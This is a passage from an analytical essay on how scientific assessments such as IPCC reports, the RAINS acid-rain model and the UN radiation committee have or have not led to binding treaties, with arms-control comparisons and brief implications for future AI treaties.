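| 2013–14 | Extremely likely the main cause | Paris Agreement, 2015 | A duty to set a target, but not to meet it |

The 1990 report has the most direct connection to a treaty. Governments adopted it that year, and on 11 December the UN General Assembly set up a committee to negotiate a convention, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 March* (1995). The committee met from February 1991 to May 1992 and produced the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. The report helped, but governments were already considering a treaty. When the General Assembly endorsed the new panel in 1988, it asked for advice on what a possible climate convention might contain.

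The climate panel's first report did not persuade governments to agree to binding limits on emissions. The climate convention gives industrialised countries only the "aim" of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. *US U-Turn on Climate Change* (Raghavan, 1996) reproduces a news agency report that attributes this to President George Bush's refusal to sign anything stronger. The European governments that wanted a firm target had read the same panel report.

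In January 2001, member governments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) approved the finding that most of the recent warming was likely due to greenhouse gases. Two months later, President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol because it exempted most of the world, including China and India, and would in his view harm the American economy. He also called the science incomplete and asked the US National Academy of Sciences to check it. The Academy broadly agreed with the IPCC, but Bush did not change his decision.

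By the Copenhagen conference of December 2009, the IPCC had raised its estimate to "very likely" and shared a Nobel Peace Prize. The United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa drafted a short accord that invited countries to list their own pledges. The full conference "took note" of the accord instead of adopting it, because decisions required consensus and a few governments objected.

The table makes the connection look closer than it is. Climate conferences take place every year, so some diplomatic event will follow any report within months. Governments also time the reports to suit the negotiations, as in the argument over the 2028 stocktake.

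### Whether the consensus came before Kyoto

Governments began the process that led to Kyoto at the convention's first conference, in Berlin, where they adopted the Berlin Mandate on 7 April 1995. In it, they declared the convention's existing commitments "not adequate" and called for "a protocol or another legal instrument" with numerical objectives for industrialised countries, for dates such as 2005, 2010 and 2020. The IPCC's members approved the sentence about a "discernible human influence" in Madrid nearly eight months later, so that finding cannot explain why the negotiations started.

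The convention required governments to review their commitments at this first conference. In September 1994 an alliance of small island states had proposed a draft protocol requiring industrialised countries to cut carbon dioxide emissions to 20% below 1990 levels by 2005. China and OPEC, the group of oil exporters, said that neither the science nor the countries' own progress reports yet justified negotiations. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's analysis of the Berlin conference, the most notable change came from India, which had opposed a protocol but now wrote the first draft of a decision. The main bloc of developing countries would not endorse the draft, so India gathered the support of 72 states. Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister and president of the conference, spent the last night carrying proposals between delegations until they reached a deal.

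Scientists had agreed on a good deal by then, even without the Madrid finding. In 1990 the IPCC was certain that emissions were strengthening the greenhouse effect. It calculated that keeping carbon dioxide at its existing concentration would require immediate emissions cuts of more than 60%. On those figures, returning emissions to 1990 levels was too weak an aim. Scientists had not yet detected human-caused warming in the temperature record, but the science of CFCs had been at a similar stage when governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

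The Berlin Mandate left open whether countries would be legally obliged to meet their targets, as *Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol* (Depledge, 2000), a textual history written for the climate convention's secretariat, makes clear. The mandate is nonetheless often described as a decision to negotiate binding targets. Small island states and the European Union wanted the targets to be legally binding, while the United States had been avoiding even the word "protocol".

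The United States changed its position on 17 July 1996, at the second conference in Geneva, when Timothy Wirth, the State Department's under-secretary for global affairs, endorsed the IPCC's new report and called for a binding medium-term target. *Highlights of FCCC COP-2* (1996), a daily bulletin from the conference, records that he called the report a basis for urgent action and urged countries not to let those "bent on obfuscating the results" delay it. The next day ministers produced the Geneva Declaration (UNFCCC, *Ministerial Declaration*, 1996), which endorses the report as the most authoritative assessment available and repeats its finding of a discernible human influence on the climate. The ministers also instructed their negotiators to seek "quantified legally-binding objectives", which the Berlin Mandate had not mentioned.

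Agreement on the legal form then spread quickly. By April 1997, according to the draft treaty, every proposal except Australia's favoured binding targets. In October the chairman of the talks, the Argentine diplomat Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, wrote "shall" into the clause on emissions, which made the targets obligatory. Depledge notes that nobody challenged it after that.

The report may have contributed to Kyoto's most distinctive legal feature, its binding targets, but its effect seems to have been modest. The European Union and the island states had wanted such targets before the report appeared. Wirth was already convinced too. As a senator in 1988, he had arranged the hearing at which the NASA scientist James Hansen told Congress that global warming had begun. The report probably helped him win an argument within his own government and answer critics abroad.

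The new American position also had advantages unrelated to science. Morrissey (1996) explained in *Global Climate Change*, a briefing for the US Congress, that "medium-term" meant some time between 2010 and 2020, late enough for companies to replace old equipment on their normal schedule. The United States was about to miss its earlier aim of returning emissions to their 1990 level by 2000. Its carbon dioxide emissions in 1995 were 4.8% above that level, and Wirth's colleague Eileen Claussen confirmed at a press briefing in Geneva that the country would miss the aim. American officials could replace this voluntary goal with a binding one that a later administration would have to meet. They also wanted to let countries buy and sell emissions permits, which would lower the cost.

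The IPCC's report did not persuade governments that expected to lose from a treaty. All the panel's members had approved the report's summaries by consensus. Seven months later, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 8–19 July 1996* (1996), Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Venezuela, Nigeria, Iran and others argued that the report was too uncertain to support recommendations. Iran's delegate claimed it confirmed that linking climate change to greenhouse gases was scientifically impossible. OPEC complained that the IPCC "broke the rules" by implying that scientists agreed. Russia objected, correctly, that the report did not identify a permissible level of human influence.

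The convention's scientific committee drafted two paragraphs, one treating the panel's report as a basis for urgent action and the other asking governments only to take it into account. The conference deleted both. Sixteen delegations objected to the Geneva Declaration, so governments only took note of it. The oil exporters had agreed to the report's text and then denied that anything followed from it, which gives little support to the idea that approving an assessment commits a government to its implications.

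### Why Kyoto bound so few countries

Under the Protocol, industrialised countries had to cut their combined emissions to an average of at least 5% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. Each had its own target, such as a cut of 8% for the European Union, 7% for the United States and 6% for Japan and Canada. The United Nations notes in a legal introduction to the treaty that most rich countries' emissions had risen substantially since 1990, so they would have to cut by more than these percentages.

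Developing countries had no new commitments because the Berlin Mandate had ruled them out, on the grounds that rich countries had caused most of the problem and had promised to act first. Developing countries could also point out that rich countries were not keeping that promise. In Geneva, Thailand's delegate said that nobody could expect new commitments from developing countries soon, given the industrialised countries' performance.

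This exemption made the treaty very hard to pass in Washington. Morrissey reported in October 1996 that many members of Congress already thought the Berlin Mandate flawed because it treated the two groups differently, and feared that American companies would suffer. On 25 July 1997, more than four months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. It advised the president not to sign any agreement that would seriously harm the US economy, or that limited industrialised countries' emissions without also setting specific, scheduled commitments for developing countries in the same period.

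The resolution was not binding, but ratification needs two thirds of the Senate, so President Clinton's negotiators knew that the treaty they were about to conclude had almost no chance there. His administration signed it in November 1998 and never submitted it for a vote. Wirth's change of position in Geneva had won the support of the executive branch, which negotiates treaties, but not of the Senate, which must consent to them. A forecaster who counted the United States as a supporter of binding targets in 1996 would have correctly expected the treaty to include them but wrongly expected the United States to join.

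Without the United States, the treaty nearly failed to enter into force. It needed 55 countries to ratify, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The American share was about 36% and Russia's about 17%. Once the United States refused, the remaining industrialised countries accounted for about 64%, and only about 47% without Russia. Russia could therefore decide whether the treaty took effect, and it delayed ratifying until late 2004. Russia had to do little to meet its target, which was to stay at its 1990 level, because the collapse of Soviet industry had already taken its emissions well below that.

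The Kyoto Protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption and nearly ten after the Berlin conference. Canada had ratified it, but by 2009 Canadian emissions were about a sixth higher than in 1990. In December 2011 the Canadian government announced that it would withdraw, saying compliance would have meant buying about 14 billion Canadian dollars' worth of emissions credits from abroad. The withdrawal took effect a year later, about two weeks before the target period ended.

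In 2012 governments agreed on a second round of targets, to run until 2020. Japan, Russia and New Zealand declined to take part, and the countries that joined produced only about 15% of the world's emissions. The amendment that set these targets entered into force on 31 December 2020, the day the second round ended.

The countries that remained bound by their targets met them as a group, partly because eastern European emissions had fallen. But the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry rose from roughly 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to about 30 billion in 2005 and more than 35 billion in 2015. China's share grew from about a tenth to more than a quarter over the same period. By the time Kyoto became law, most of the growth was coming from countries whose emissions it did not limit.

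### Greater confidence and weaker targets

In 1995 the IPCC reported a "discernible" human influence on the climate. By 2013 it put the probability that people had caused most of the warming since the middle of the twentieth century at 95% or higher. Over the same period, governments moved from binding targets to voluntary ones, which suggests that agreement among scientists does not reliably lead to binding commitments.

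The Paris Agreement of 2015 is a treaty, but it does not legally require a country to achieve its emissions target. Each country must submit its own target, report on its progress and submit a new target every five years. In the conference's final hours, American officials noticed that the draft said developed countries "shall" adopt economy-wide emissions cuts, the word that had made Kyoto's targets binding, and they insisted on "should". With "shall", President Obama would probably have needed the Senate's consent to join, and the United States would have stayed out.

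This weakness did help Paris gain members. Fewer than forty countries had targets under Kyoto, while more than 180, including China and India, had submitted plans by the end of the Paris conference. Those plans covered well over 90% of global emissions. An agreement that gets modest cuts from everyone may reduce emissions more than one that binds a small and shrinking group. This is a good argument for Paris as policy and against assuming that a binding treaty is always better. But it also gives governments a reason to avoid binding rules however sure the scientists are, so it doesn't help predict such rules from scientific reports. The wider membership has not been secure either, since the United States has joined Paris and left it twice.

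Another explanation is that the IPCC was becoming more certain about a point the main governments no longer disputed. Bush objected to Kyoto mainly because of its cost to the United States and its exemption for China, and greater certainty that people cause warming does not settle who should pay to stop it. Sunstein's comparison with ozone supports this explanation, since Americans stood to lose from Kyoto in the estimates he used.

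Climate policy itself also provides some evidence. In 2016 governments amended the Montreal Protocol to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, the greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs in refrigerators. The cuts are binding for developed and developing countries alike. The US Senate approved the amendment by 69 votes to 27 in 2022. The amendment relied on the same body of climate research, but companies already had substitutes to sell, and the treaty's trade restrictions penalised countries that stayed outside.

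The Montreal Protocol's review clause also let a large majority tighten limits for every member in response to new science, whereas Kyoto allowed no change to a country's target without its written consent. The members of the climate convention have never agreed on voting rules. The IPCC's 2001 and 2007 reports could therefore lead to stricter limits only through another negotiation, which any determined group could block.

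Another defence of the reports is that they have shaped national law, which binds companies more directly than most treaties. In December 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order requiring the government to cut emissions to at least 25% below 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The judges took that figure from a range in the IPCC's 2007 report. Earlier that year, Britain had raised its statutory target for 2050 from an 80% cut to net zero, after official advice that drew on an IPCC report about warming of 1.5°C. In 2025 the International Court of Justice, relying heavily on the IPCC, advised that countries are not completely free to choose their Paris targets and must make serious efforts to meet them. Its opinion is not binding, but national courts may follow it.

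These examples show that a report can acquire legal force without a new treaty, sometimes more than a decade after publication. But most of them come from countries whose governments or courts were already sympathetic. National rules are also easier to repeal than treaties. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, relied partly on the IPCC when it found in 2009 that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which allowed it to regulate them. In 2025 the agency proposed to revoke that finding.

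## Acid rain, mercury and forests: assessments with and without a treaty

The ozone and climate cases are poor guides to how often assessments lead to binding rules, because they are famous partly for the treaties that followed. Suppose ten assessments have led to treaties. If another ten did not, the chance of a treaty is one in two, but if another ninety did not, it is one in ten. Studying the ten successes more closely cannot show which is true. This is a selection problem, since the outcome forecasters want to predict affects which cases they hear about.

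Nobody has a complete list of assessments, so we can't calculate how often they lead to treaties. Less famous cases can still show what happens when governments accept the science but do little, or wait years to act. The count also depends on when it is made, since a list compiled in 2008 would have recorded mercury as an assessment without a treaty, but governments adopted a mercury treaty in 2013.

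### Acid rain

In the late 1960s the Swedish scientist Svante Odén argued that sulphur from British and continental chimneys was acidifying Scandinavian lakes. In 1977 a study by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, confirmed that large amounts of sulphur crossed European borders. Two years later, Western and Communist governments met in Geneva and signed the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution, a framework convention that set no limits on emissions. Science was only one reason for the convention. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had also been looking for a subject on which East and West could cooperate.

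The convention took over a monitoring programme called EMEP, whose stations sampled air and rain across Europe. EMEP's modellers estimated how much of each country's sulphur fell on each of the others, so governments could no longer plausibly deny exporting pollution.

The Helsinki Protocol of 1985 set the first limits. Each member had to cut its sulphur emissions, or the amount crossing its borders, by 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. The 30% was a round number that enough governments would accept, and was not derived from what lakes or forests could tolerate. Britain, Poland and the United States did not join. West Germany had resisted controls until 1982, when the public became alarmed that its forests were dying. The mass death that many Germans feared never happened, so an exaggerated forecast probably helped to produce the treaty.

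A flat rate is simple, but it counts a tonne of sulphur that falls in the sea the same as a tonne that falls on a vulnerable lake. For the next protocol, governments wanted limits that reflected the damage, so they used RAINS, a computer model from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, near Vienna.

### How RAINS turned critical loads into national limits

The calculation started from critical loads. *The use of critical loads in emission reduction agreements in Europe* defines these as the largest deposits of a pollutant that do not make damage to forest soils and surface waters more likely. The method had six steps:

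1. Scientists calculated and mapped the critical load for each part of Europe, using national data where they existed and a European database elsewhere. The most sensitive areas were mostly in the north and centre of the continent.
2. Modellers projected each country's emissions from its expected energy use and existing pollution controls.
3. They used the EMEP results to estimate how much of each country's sulphur would land in each square of the map.
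4. For each country, they ranked the available measures, such as cleaner fuel or filters on power stations, from cheapest to most expensive.
5. Negotiators chose an environmental target. Even the best technology could not bring every area below its critical load, so they worked with the aim of closing 60% of the gap between actual deposits and the critical load.
6. The model searched for the combination of national cuts that would meet the target at the lowest total cost.

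An invented example shows how the last step works. A lake district can tolerate 300 tonnes of sulphur a year and receives 1,300, so closing 60% of the gap means reducing the amount that lands there by 600 tonnes. One tonne in ten of country A's emissions lands there, compared with one in forty of country B's. Cutting a tonne of emissions costs A €500 and B €200. To reduce the sulphur reaching the lakes by one tonne, A must cut ten tonnes at a cost of €5,000, while B must cut forty at a cost of €8,000. The cheapest plan therefore starts with A, although A pays more for each tonne it cuts. As A runs out of cheap measures, its costs rise, and once they pass €800 a tonne, cutting in B becomes cheaper. RAINS solved this problem for all the countries and map squares together.

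At first the RAINS model could only estimate the results of cuts that someone else proposed. *The RAINS model* (Amann, Cofala and colleagues, 2004) reports that negotiators took an interest only after it could also search for the cheapest plan. It then produced a figure for each country and a reason why the figures differed. Governments could leave the technical differences between countries to the model and argue about how ambitious to be and who should pay. The paper summarises this attitude as "Let's put the facts on the table, we will fight about politics later."

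Amann and colleagues built the model, so they had reason to think well of it, but the treaty's terms support their view. Under the Oslo Protocol of 1994, Germany had to cut its sulphur emissions by 83% from 1980 levels by 2000, and Spain by only 35%. Governments probably would not have agreed to such different obligations without a shared calculation. But they did not simply adopt the model's results, and Britain bargained for a slow schedule of 50% by 2000 and 80% only by 2010. The calculation also depended on political choices, such as minimising Europe's total cost rather than making the biggest polluters pay most.

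The assessment strongly affected the 1994 limits, but by then the convention was fifteen years old and its members had already accepted one round of cuts. The later ozone assessments also informed an existing treaty. Neither of the AI assessments has a treaty to inform, which weakens acid rain as evidence that they will lead to one.

### Mercury

Mercury damages the nervous system, accumulates in fish and travels long distances through the air. In February 2001 UNEP's Governing Council, where environment ministers met, asked for a global assessment, which UNEP published in 2002. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *A Brief History of the International Negotiations on Mercury*, governments considered it in February 2003 and noted that there was enough evidence to justify immediate national action. They did not agree to negotiate a treaty, but asked one another for views on what to do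 next. At their meetings in 2005 and 2007 they relied mainly on voluntary measures and kept a treaty as an option.

The United States was a large part of the reason. A story by the news agency IRIN, republished in People's World, reported that the Bush administration had opposed binding measures although most council members supported them. Down To Earth's *Global treaty to control neurotoxin* adds that China and India had also sought voluntary cuts.

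Barack Obama became president in January 2009. On Monday 16 February, the first day of the council's next session, an American official proposed a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *Obama administration proposes binding international mercury treaty* (2009). Down To Earth reported that the United States, China and India agreed two days later to consider one, and by Friday the council had approved negotiations. *U.N. Reaches Landmark Agreement to Reduce Global Mercury Pollution* (2009), a press release from the environmental campaign group NRDC, says the American reversal influenced China and India to change their positions too. NRDC had an obvious motive to praise the new president, but the timing supports its account, because new findings about mercury are unlikely to have changed three governments' minds in the same week.

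Research continued: in 2005 the council asked for a report on the mercury trade, and in 2007 it asked for another on emissions. A working group then requested analyses of costs, benefits and substitutes. Most of this work was about what governments could do and what it would cost. It may have made a treaty easier to accept, but it did not change the American position before the election.

Governments adopted the Minamata Convention in October 2013. It bans new mercury mines, phases out existing ones, and requires controls on air emissions and small-scale gold mining, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The United States joined within a month. Its existing laws were enough to comply, so the president could accept the treaty without the Senate vote that had stopped the Kyoto Protocol. The convention entered into force in 2017.

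The assessment probably put mercury on the agenda and kept it there, but the American election largely determined when negotiations began. A forecaster in 2004 who knew only that governments had accepted the science could have wrongly predicted either a treaty within three years or no treaty at all.

Governments can also agree to negotiate a treaty and then fail for years to conclude one, as they have with plastic pollution. UNEP published a global assessment of marine plastic in October 2021, and the following March governments agreed to negotiate a binding treaty within two years. A session in Geneva in August 2025 ended without a text, and Anews' *Bangkok talks seek to bridge divisions over global plastics treaty* (2026) reports that countries remained divided over production, chemicals, financing and implementation. Delegation heads met informally in Bangkok in September 2026, ahead of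 formal negotiations due in March 2027. CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026) reports the chairman's more hopeful view. Another report on the harm would not settle these disputes, which are mostly about who must do what.

### Forests and harm across borders

Forests are the clearest case of repeated assessment without a treaty. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization has published global forest assessments since 1948. Several rich countries wanted a forest convention at the 1992 Rio summit, but governments agreed on a statement of principles whose title begins "Non-legally binding". After fifteen more years of talks, they adopted another forest instrument, which also has "non-legally binding" in its title.

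The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov tried to explain such failures in *Science and International Environmental Policy* (2006). He compared ozone and acid rain, which had treaties, with forests and coral reefs, which did not, and so avoided most of the selection problem. He distinguished between knowledge of how large a problem is, what causes it, and what harm it does across borders, and argued that governments need to know about cross-border harm before they will make a treaty. Otherwise, they cannot tell what they would gain from another country's restraint. Researchers knew a lot about how fast forests were disappearing and why, but had much less reliable evidence that clearing them in one country harmed people in another.

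A wider set of cases gives the argument mixed support.

| Problem | Evidence of harm across borders | What governments agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Strong on the mechanism | Binding limits from 1987 |
| Acid rain | Strong | Binding limits from 1985 |
| Mercury | Strong | Binding controls in 2013 |
| Climate | Very strong | Binding targets for some countries, then voluntary ones |
| Forests | Weak, apart from effects on climate | No forest treaty |
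| Desertification | Weak | A binding convention in 1994, with few specific duties |

The climate case shows that evidence of harm across borders is not enough to produce lasting limits, and the six-year delay over mercury suggests the same. Governments made a desertification treaty without such evidence, largely because African countries asked for one at Rio. But that treaty imposes few serious obligations, so Dimitrov could reasonably reply that his argument still holds for treaties that do.

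Forests have become a harder case for him. Scientists now know that clearing forests releases a great deal of carbon dioxide, which affects every country, but there is still no forest treaty. One explanation is that governments deal with these emissions in the climate talks, and the Paris Agreement has an article on forests. Another is that forests stand on national territory and clearing them provides timber and farmland. Malaysia and India resisted a convention in 1992 partly because they saw it as an attempt by rich countries to control their resources. Better evidence that clearing forests harms other countries might not have changed their minds, since they would still have borne much of the cost of a convention.

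I think the argument still holds as a claim about what is usually necessary for demanding treaties, though six cases are too few to establish even that. For AI, it implies that an assessment showing how a system built in one country could injure people in another would do more to bring about a treaty than a longer list of what AI systems can do.

### Studies that code many treaties

Two research projects tried to get beyond individual cases by coding many international regimes, the rules and institutions that states build around a treaty. The Oslo-Seattle Project, which Edward Miles, Arild Underdal and colleagues published as *Environmental Regime Effectiveness* (2002), covered 14 regimes. The researchers divided these by component and period into 44 cases, 37 of them usable. The International Regimes Database, which Breitmeier, Young and Zürn used in *Analyzing International Environmental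 Regimes* (2006), covered 23 regimes divided into 92 elements. Two experts independently coded 80 of the elements and one expert coded the other 12, making 172 codings.

Breitmeier, Underdal and Young (2011), in *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, compared the two databases. They measured how poor understanding of a problem correlated with results, controlling for one other factor at a time, such as conflicting interests or voting rules. On a scale where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none, the average correlations in the Oslo-Seattle data were −0.36 with changes in states' behaviour and −0.31 with solving the problem. In the larger database, they were −0.30 with compliance and −0.20 with improvement in the problem. These relationships are moderate to weak, but in all four, poorer understanding went with worse results.

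Good knowledge of the problem appeared in all but one of the combinations of conditions associated with success in the Oslo-Seattle data, and in every one in the larger database. But it never guaranteed success. Poor knowledge did the most damage when states' interests also conflicted, which suggests that research may help even in politically difficult areas.

In the larger database, regimes with legally binding rules contributed less to improving the problem (an average correlation of −0.27), which should worry people who treat binding rules as the goal. The authors suggest that states may become more reluctant to accept binding commitments as rules become more demanding, but they find only weak support for this in their data.

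Neither dataset can show how often assessments lead to treaties, because both include only existing regimes and measure how well they worked, not why states created them. Forests, for example, appear only through an agreement on the tropical timber trade. Treaties could also produce knowledge rather than result from it. In the Oslo-Seattle data, regimes that improved knowledge of the problem changed behaviour more, with an average correlation of 0.59, and the EMEP programme shows how an existing treaty can pay for years of research. The samples are small, and two experts' judgements of the same element are not independent cases.

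Breitmeier and colleagues suggest adding more regimes, and note that a UN register lists 272 environmental treaties and related instruments. Adding regimes would help explain why some treaties work better than others. But to estimate how often an assessment leads to a treaty, researchers would have to start from a list of assessments, including the forgotten ones, and record what governments did after each.

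## Arms control treaties made without a prior risk assessment

Governments have also made binding treaties on dangerous technology without waiting for an international panel to assess the danger. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 is the clearest example. The Partial Test Ban of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 are less clear examples, because in each case a UN expert group reported before governments signed. But none of those reports was the reason the governments that mattered most agreed when they did.

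These four treaties show that an assessment isn't necessary for binding rules, but not that a crisis or a campaign is enough, because all four are successes and many other arms talks have failed.

### The Partial Test Ban

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test called Bravo. The bomb was about a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Radioactive debris, or fallout, landed on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and one of them died. Japanese officials then began checking tuna for radioactivity to reassure shoppers, but found more contaminated fish. In *Political Fallout*, the historian Toshihiro Higuchi traces Japan's antinuclear movement to the panic that followed.

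The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in October 1958. They spent most of the next five years arguing about inspections, as Burr and Montford recount in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003). Instruments that detect underground explosions also detect earthquakes, so the Americans wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. In the early 1960s they usually asked for 20 visits a year. They later lowered this to eight to ten, and President Kennedy was willing to consider five. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would accept no more than two or three. He thought the inspectors would be spies, and later wrote that they would have discovered how weak his country was.

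The talks continued after an informal pause in testing ended. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, the United States followed, and the two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. In October 1962, the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to nuclear war. Both governments then wanted a treaty more, but they still could not agree on inspections. In the summer of 1963 they left out underground tests and banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect without entering the other's territory. Negotiators in Moscow finished the text in less than two weeks.

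Kennedy also hoped a treaty would pressure China into abandoning its bomb program, or at least isolate the country, and his envoy thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate China too. China tested a bomb the following year anyway. The American military chiefs accepted the treaty only on condition that testing continued and monitoring improved. They gave up little, since they could keep developing weapons through underground tests, though at greater expense.

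### The UN radiation committee

An international assessment may help explain why governments cared about atmospheric tests in particular, which none of the above explains. In December 1955 the General Assembly created the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation, to which 15 countries sent scientists. It reported in 1958 and 1962. The International Atomic Energy Agency's article *UNSCEAR* credits the two reports with laying the scientific grounds for the test ban.

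The United States and Britain had supported the committee for nearly the opposite reason. According to Higuchi, they wanted a purely technical body that would keep fallout separate from the question of a test ban, and they used their larger research programmes to steer it towards reassuring conclusions. Japanese and Soviet scientists resisted, and the Japanese finding that rice could be highly contaminated affected the results. The committee's report estimated a bone marrow dose over 70 years of 160 millirem for people who got most of their calcium from milk and 960 millirem for those who got it from rice, according to extracts later reprinted by AALCO, a legal body of Asian and African governments.

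In the U.S. State Department's secret *Telegram 1310 From USUN* of May 1958, ambassador Henry Cabot Lodge warned that the forthcoming UN report would increase the pressure to stop nuclear testing, even though few of its facts were new and fallout exposed people to only a fraction of the radiation they received from medicine and nature. The draft estimated that, on the worst assumptions, continued testing could cause between 2,000 and 30,000 cases of leukaemia a year. Lodge expected such figures to get worldwide attention because they came from the UN. He advised that if Washington was moving towards a suspension of tests, it should announce this before the report came out.

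The committee published its report on 10 August. Its members had rejected a Soviet call for an immediate halt to testing by ten votes to three, as N.Z. Press Association's *Stopping A-Tests Would Benefit Health* reported. They agreed that ending contamination from nuclear explosions would benefit human health, but said that decisions about how to control it were outside their work. Twelve days after publication, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the other two powers did the same.

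A separate group of experts in Geneva finished a report on detecting secret tests one day before Eisenhower made his offer, so the first report alone may not have persuaded him. Burr and Montford think the Geneva report made the decision easier, while Higuchi attributes the pause partly to the new understanding of fallout. Both explanations are probably right, since Eisenhower was under pressure to stop testing and also needed some assurance that the Soviet Union would stop too.

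The 1962 report is weaker evidence. In it, the committee went further and wrote that permanently ending nuclear tests would benefit present and future generations. The United Nations' *Special Political Committee, 347th Meeting* (1962) records that governments approved a resolution on the report that November by 79 votes to none, with the Soviet Union among 11 abstentions. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* records that, when the General Assembly voted on testing the same week, the United States and Britain opposed a call to end all tests by January, while the Soviet bloc opposed a ban on atmospheric tests combined with an internationally monitored pause in underground tests. Khrushchev kept rejecting a partial ban until late spring 1963. The committee issued no new report in those months, so something else must have changed his mind.

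The committee seems to have had more effect on which tests governments banned than on when they banned them. Even that effect is uncertain, because a ban on the tests that spread the most fallout could also be verified without inspectors, so a government that cared only about verification would have chosen the same treaty. Higuchi adds that American opponents of arms control had developed underground testing to contain fallout without giving up tests. In that sense, the treaty dealt with the hazard the committee had studied but let the arms race continue.

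Scientific disagreement added to the pressure. In June 1956, American and British panels reached similar conclusions about genetic damage but differed sharply over the cancer risk from strontium-90, a radioactive substance that collects in bone. Campaigners argued that if experts could not agree on the risk, governments should suspend the tests as a precaution. Scientists were also petitioning governments to stop testing, and in 1959 people learned that American wheat and milk contained fallout. The UN committee was therefore one of several sources of alarm.

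### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In March 1963, when four countries had tested nuclear weapons, Kennedy said that by the 1970s the United States might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had them. Governments hardly needed a panel to assess what the weapons could do, because the bombing of Hiroshima had already shown it.

Ireland had been calling for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons since 1958, and the General Assembly endorsed the idea unanimously in 1961. The main obstacle was disagreement over West Germany's access to nuclear weapons. The United States had proposed a shared NATO nuclear fleet, partly to keep the West Germans from wanting their own bombs, but the Soviet Union thought the fleet would give the West Germans access to nuclear weapons. Once the United States dropped the plan, the two superpowers could agree, and in August 1967 they submitted identical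 drafts of the treaty. The UN Secretary-General, U Thant, published an expert report on the effects of nuclear weapons that October. The report may have helped persuade other governments, but the superpowers had already agreed by then.

The treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in 1970. Five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons, but had to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The others promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections of their civil nuclear plants, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. This was unequal, but many countries without the bomb mainly wanted to be sure their neighbours would not get one either. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built weapons, and North Korea joined, then announced its withdrawal. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy feared,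 though the treaty is only one reason.

### Biological weapons and the 1969 expert report

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 looks much more like a treaty that followed from an assessment. In December 1968 the UN General Assembly asked for a study of chemical and biological weapons, which 14 experts completed the following summer. Secretary-General U Thant published it as the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on chemical and bacteriological (biological) weapons* (1969). He urged governments to stop developing, producing and stockpiling both kinds of weapons. Less than three years later, governments signed the convention, which banned biological weapons but not chemical ones.

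But Britain had suggested a separate treaty on biological weapons in August 1968, four months before the Assembly asked for the study. It presented a complete draft on 10 July 1969, nine days after the study's date, so British officials must have written most of it beforehand.

The American decision to renounce all biological weapons mattered more. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army test site in Utah, apparently from nerve gas, and Congress held hearings. President Nixon ordered a policy review in May 1969. *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), his officials' report, noted that a small quantity of a biological agent could infect hundreds of square miles. But the agents took time to work, so planners generally did not consider them useful when troops needed quick results, and nobody could be sure of confining them to the target. Nixon announced the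 decision on 25 November 1969, citing the weapons' "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences".

Science clearly influenced Nixon, who thanked his own scientific advisers for their help. But they worked within a secret national review of how useful biological weapons were to the United States, as well as how dangerous they were. The country already had nuclear weapons to deter attacks. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, also argued that the United States had nothing to gain by showing poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

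When SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, described the growing public discussion of these weapons, it listed the UN report alongside the hearings and Nixon's review. That seems a fair measure of the report's influence. The report gave governments a common set of facts and made the subject harder to ignore, but it did not persuade the Soviet Union, which insisted until March 1971 on a single treaty that also covered chemical weapons.

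The Biological Weapons Convention entered into force in 1975 without any system of inspection. Governments had agreed about the hazard, but not all of them complied. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing, and in 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people.

### The Mine Ban Treaty

No equivalent of the radiation committee assessed the harm from landmines. The evidence came largely from surgeons with the International Committee of the Red Cross and from aid workers, who treated farmers and children injured years after the fighting ended. In 1992 six charities and campaign groups formed the International Campaign to Ban Landmines.

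Governments first tried to tighten the rules on anti-personnel mines in an existing UN convention on conventional weapons, but its members decide by consensus, and in May 1996 they agreed only on further restrictions. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited any willing government to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban. The negotiators met in Oslo, where a two-thirds majority could decide, and they refused an American request for an exception for Korea. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty, which entered into force 15 months later.

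The Red Cross published one influential study, in 1996, but it examined whether mines were militarily useful. It concluded from past wars that they had seldom made a decisive difference. As with biological weapons, a ban was easier to argue for if it would not weaken armies much.

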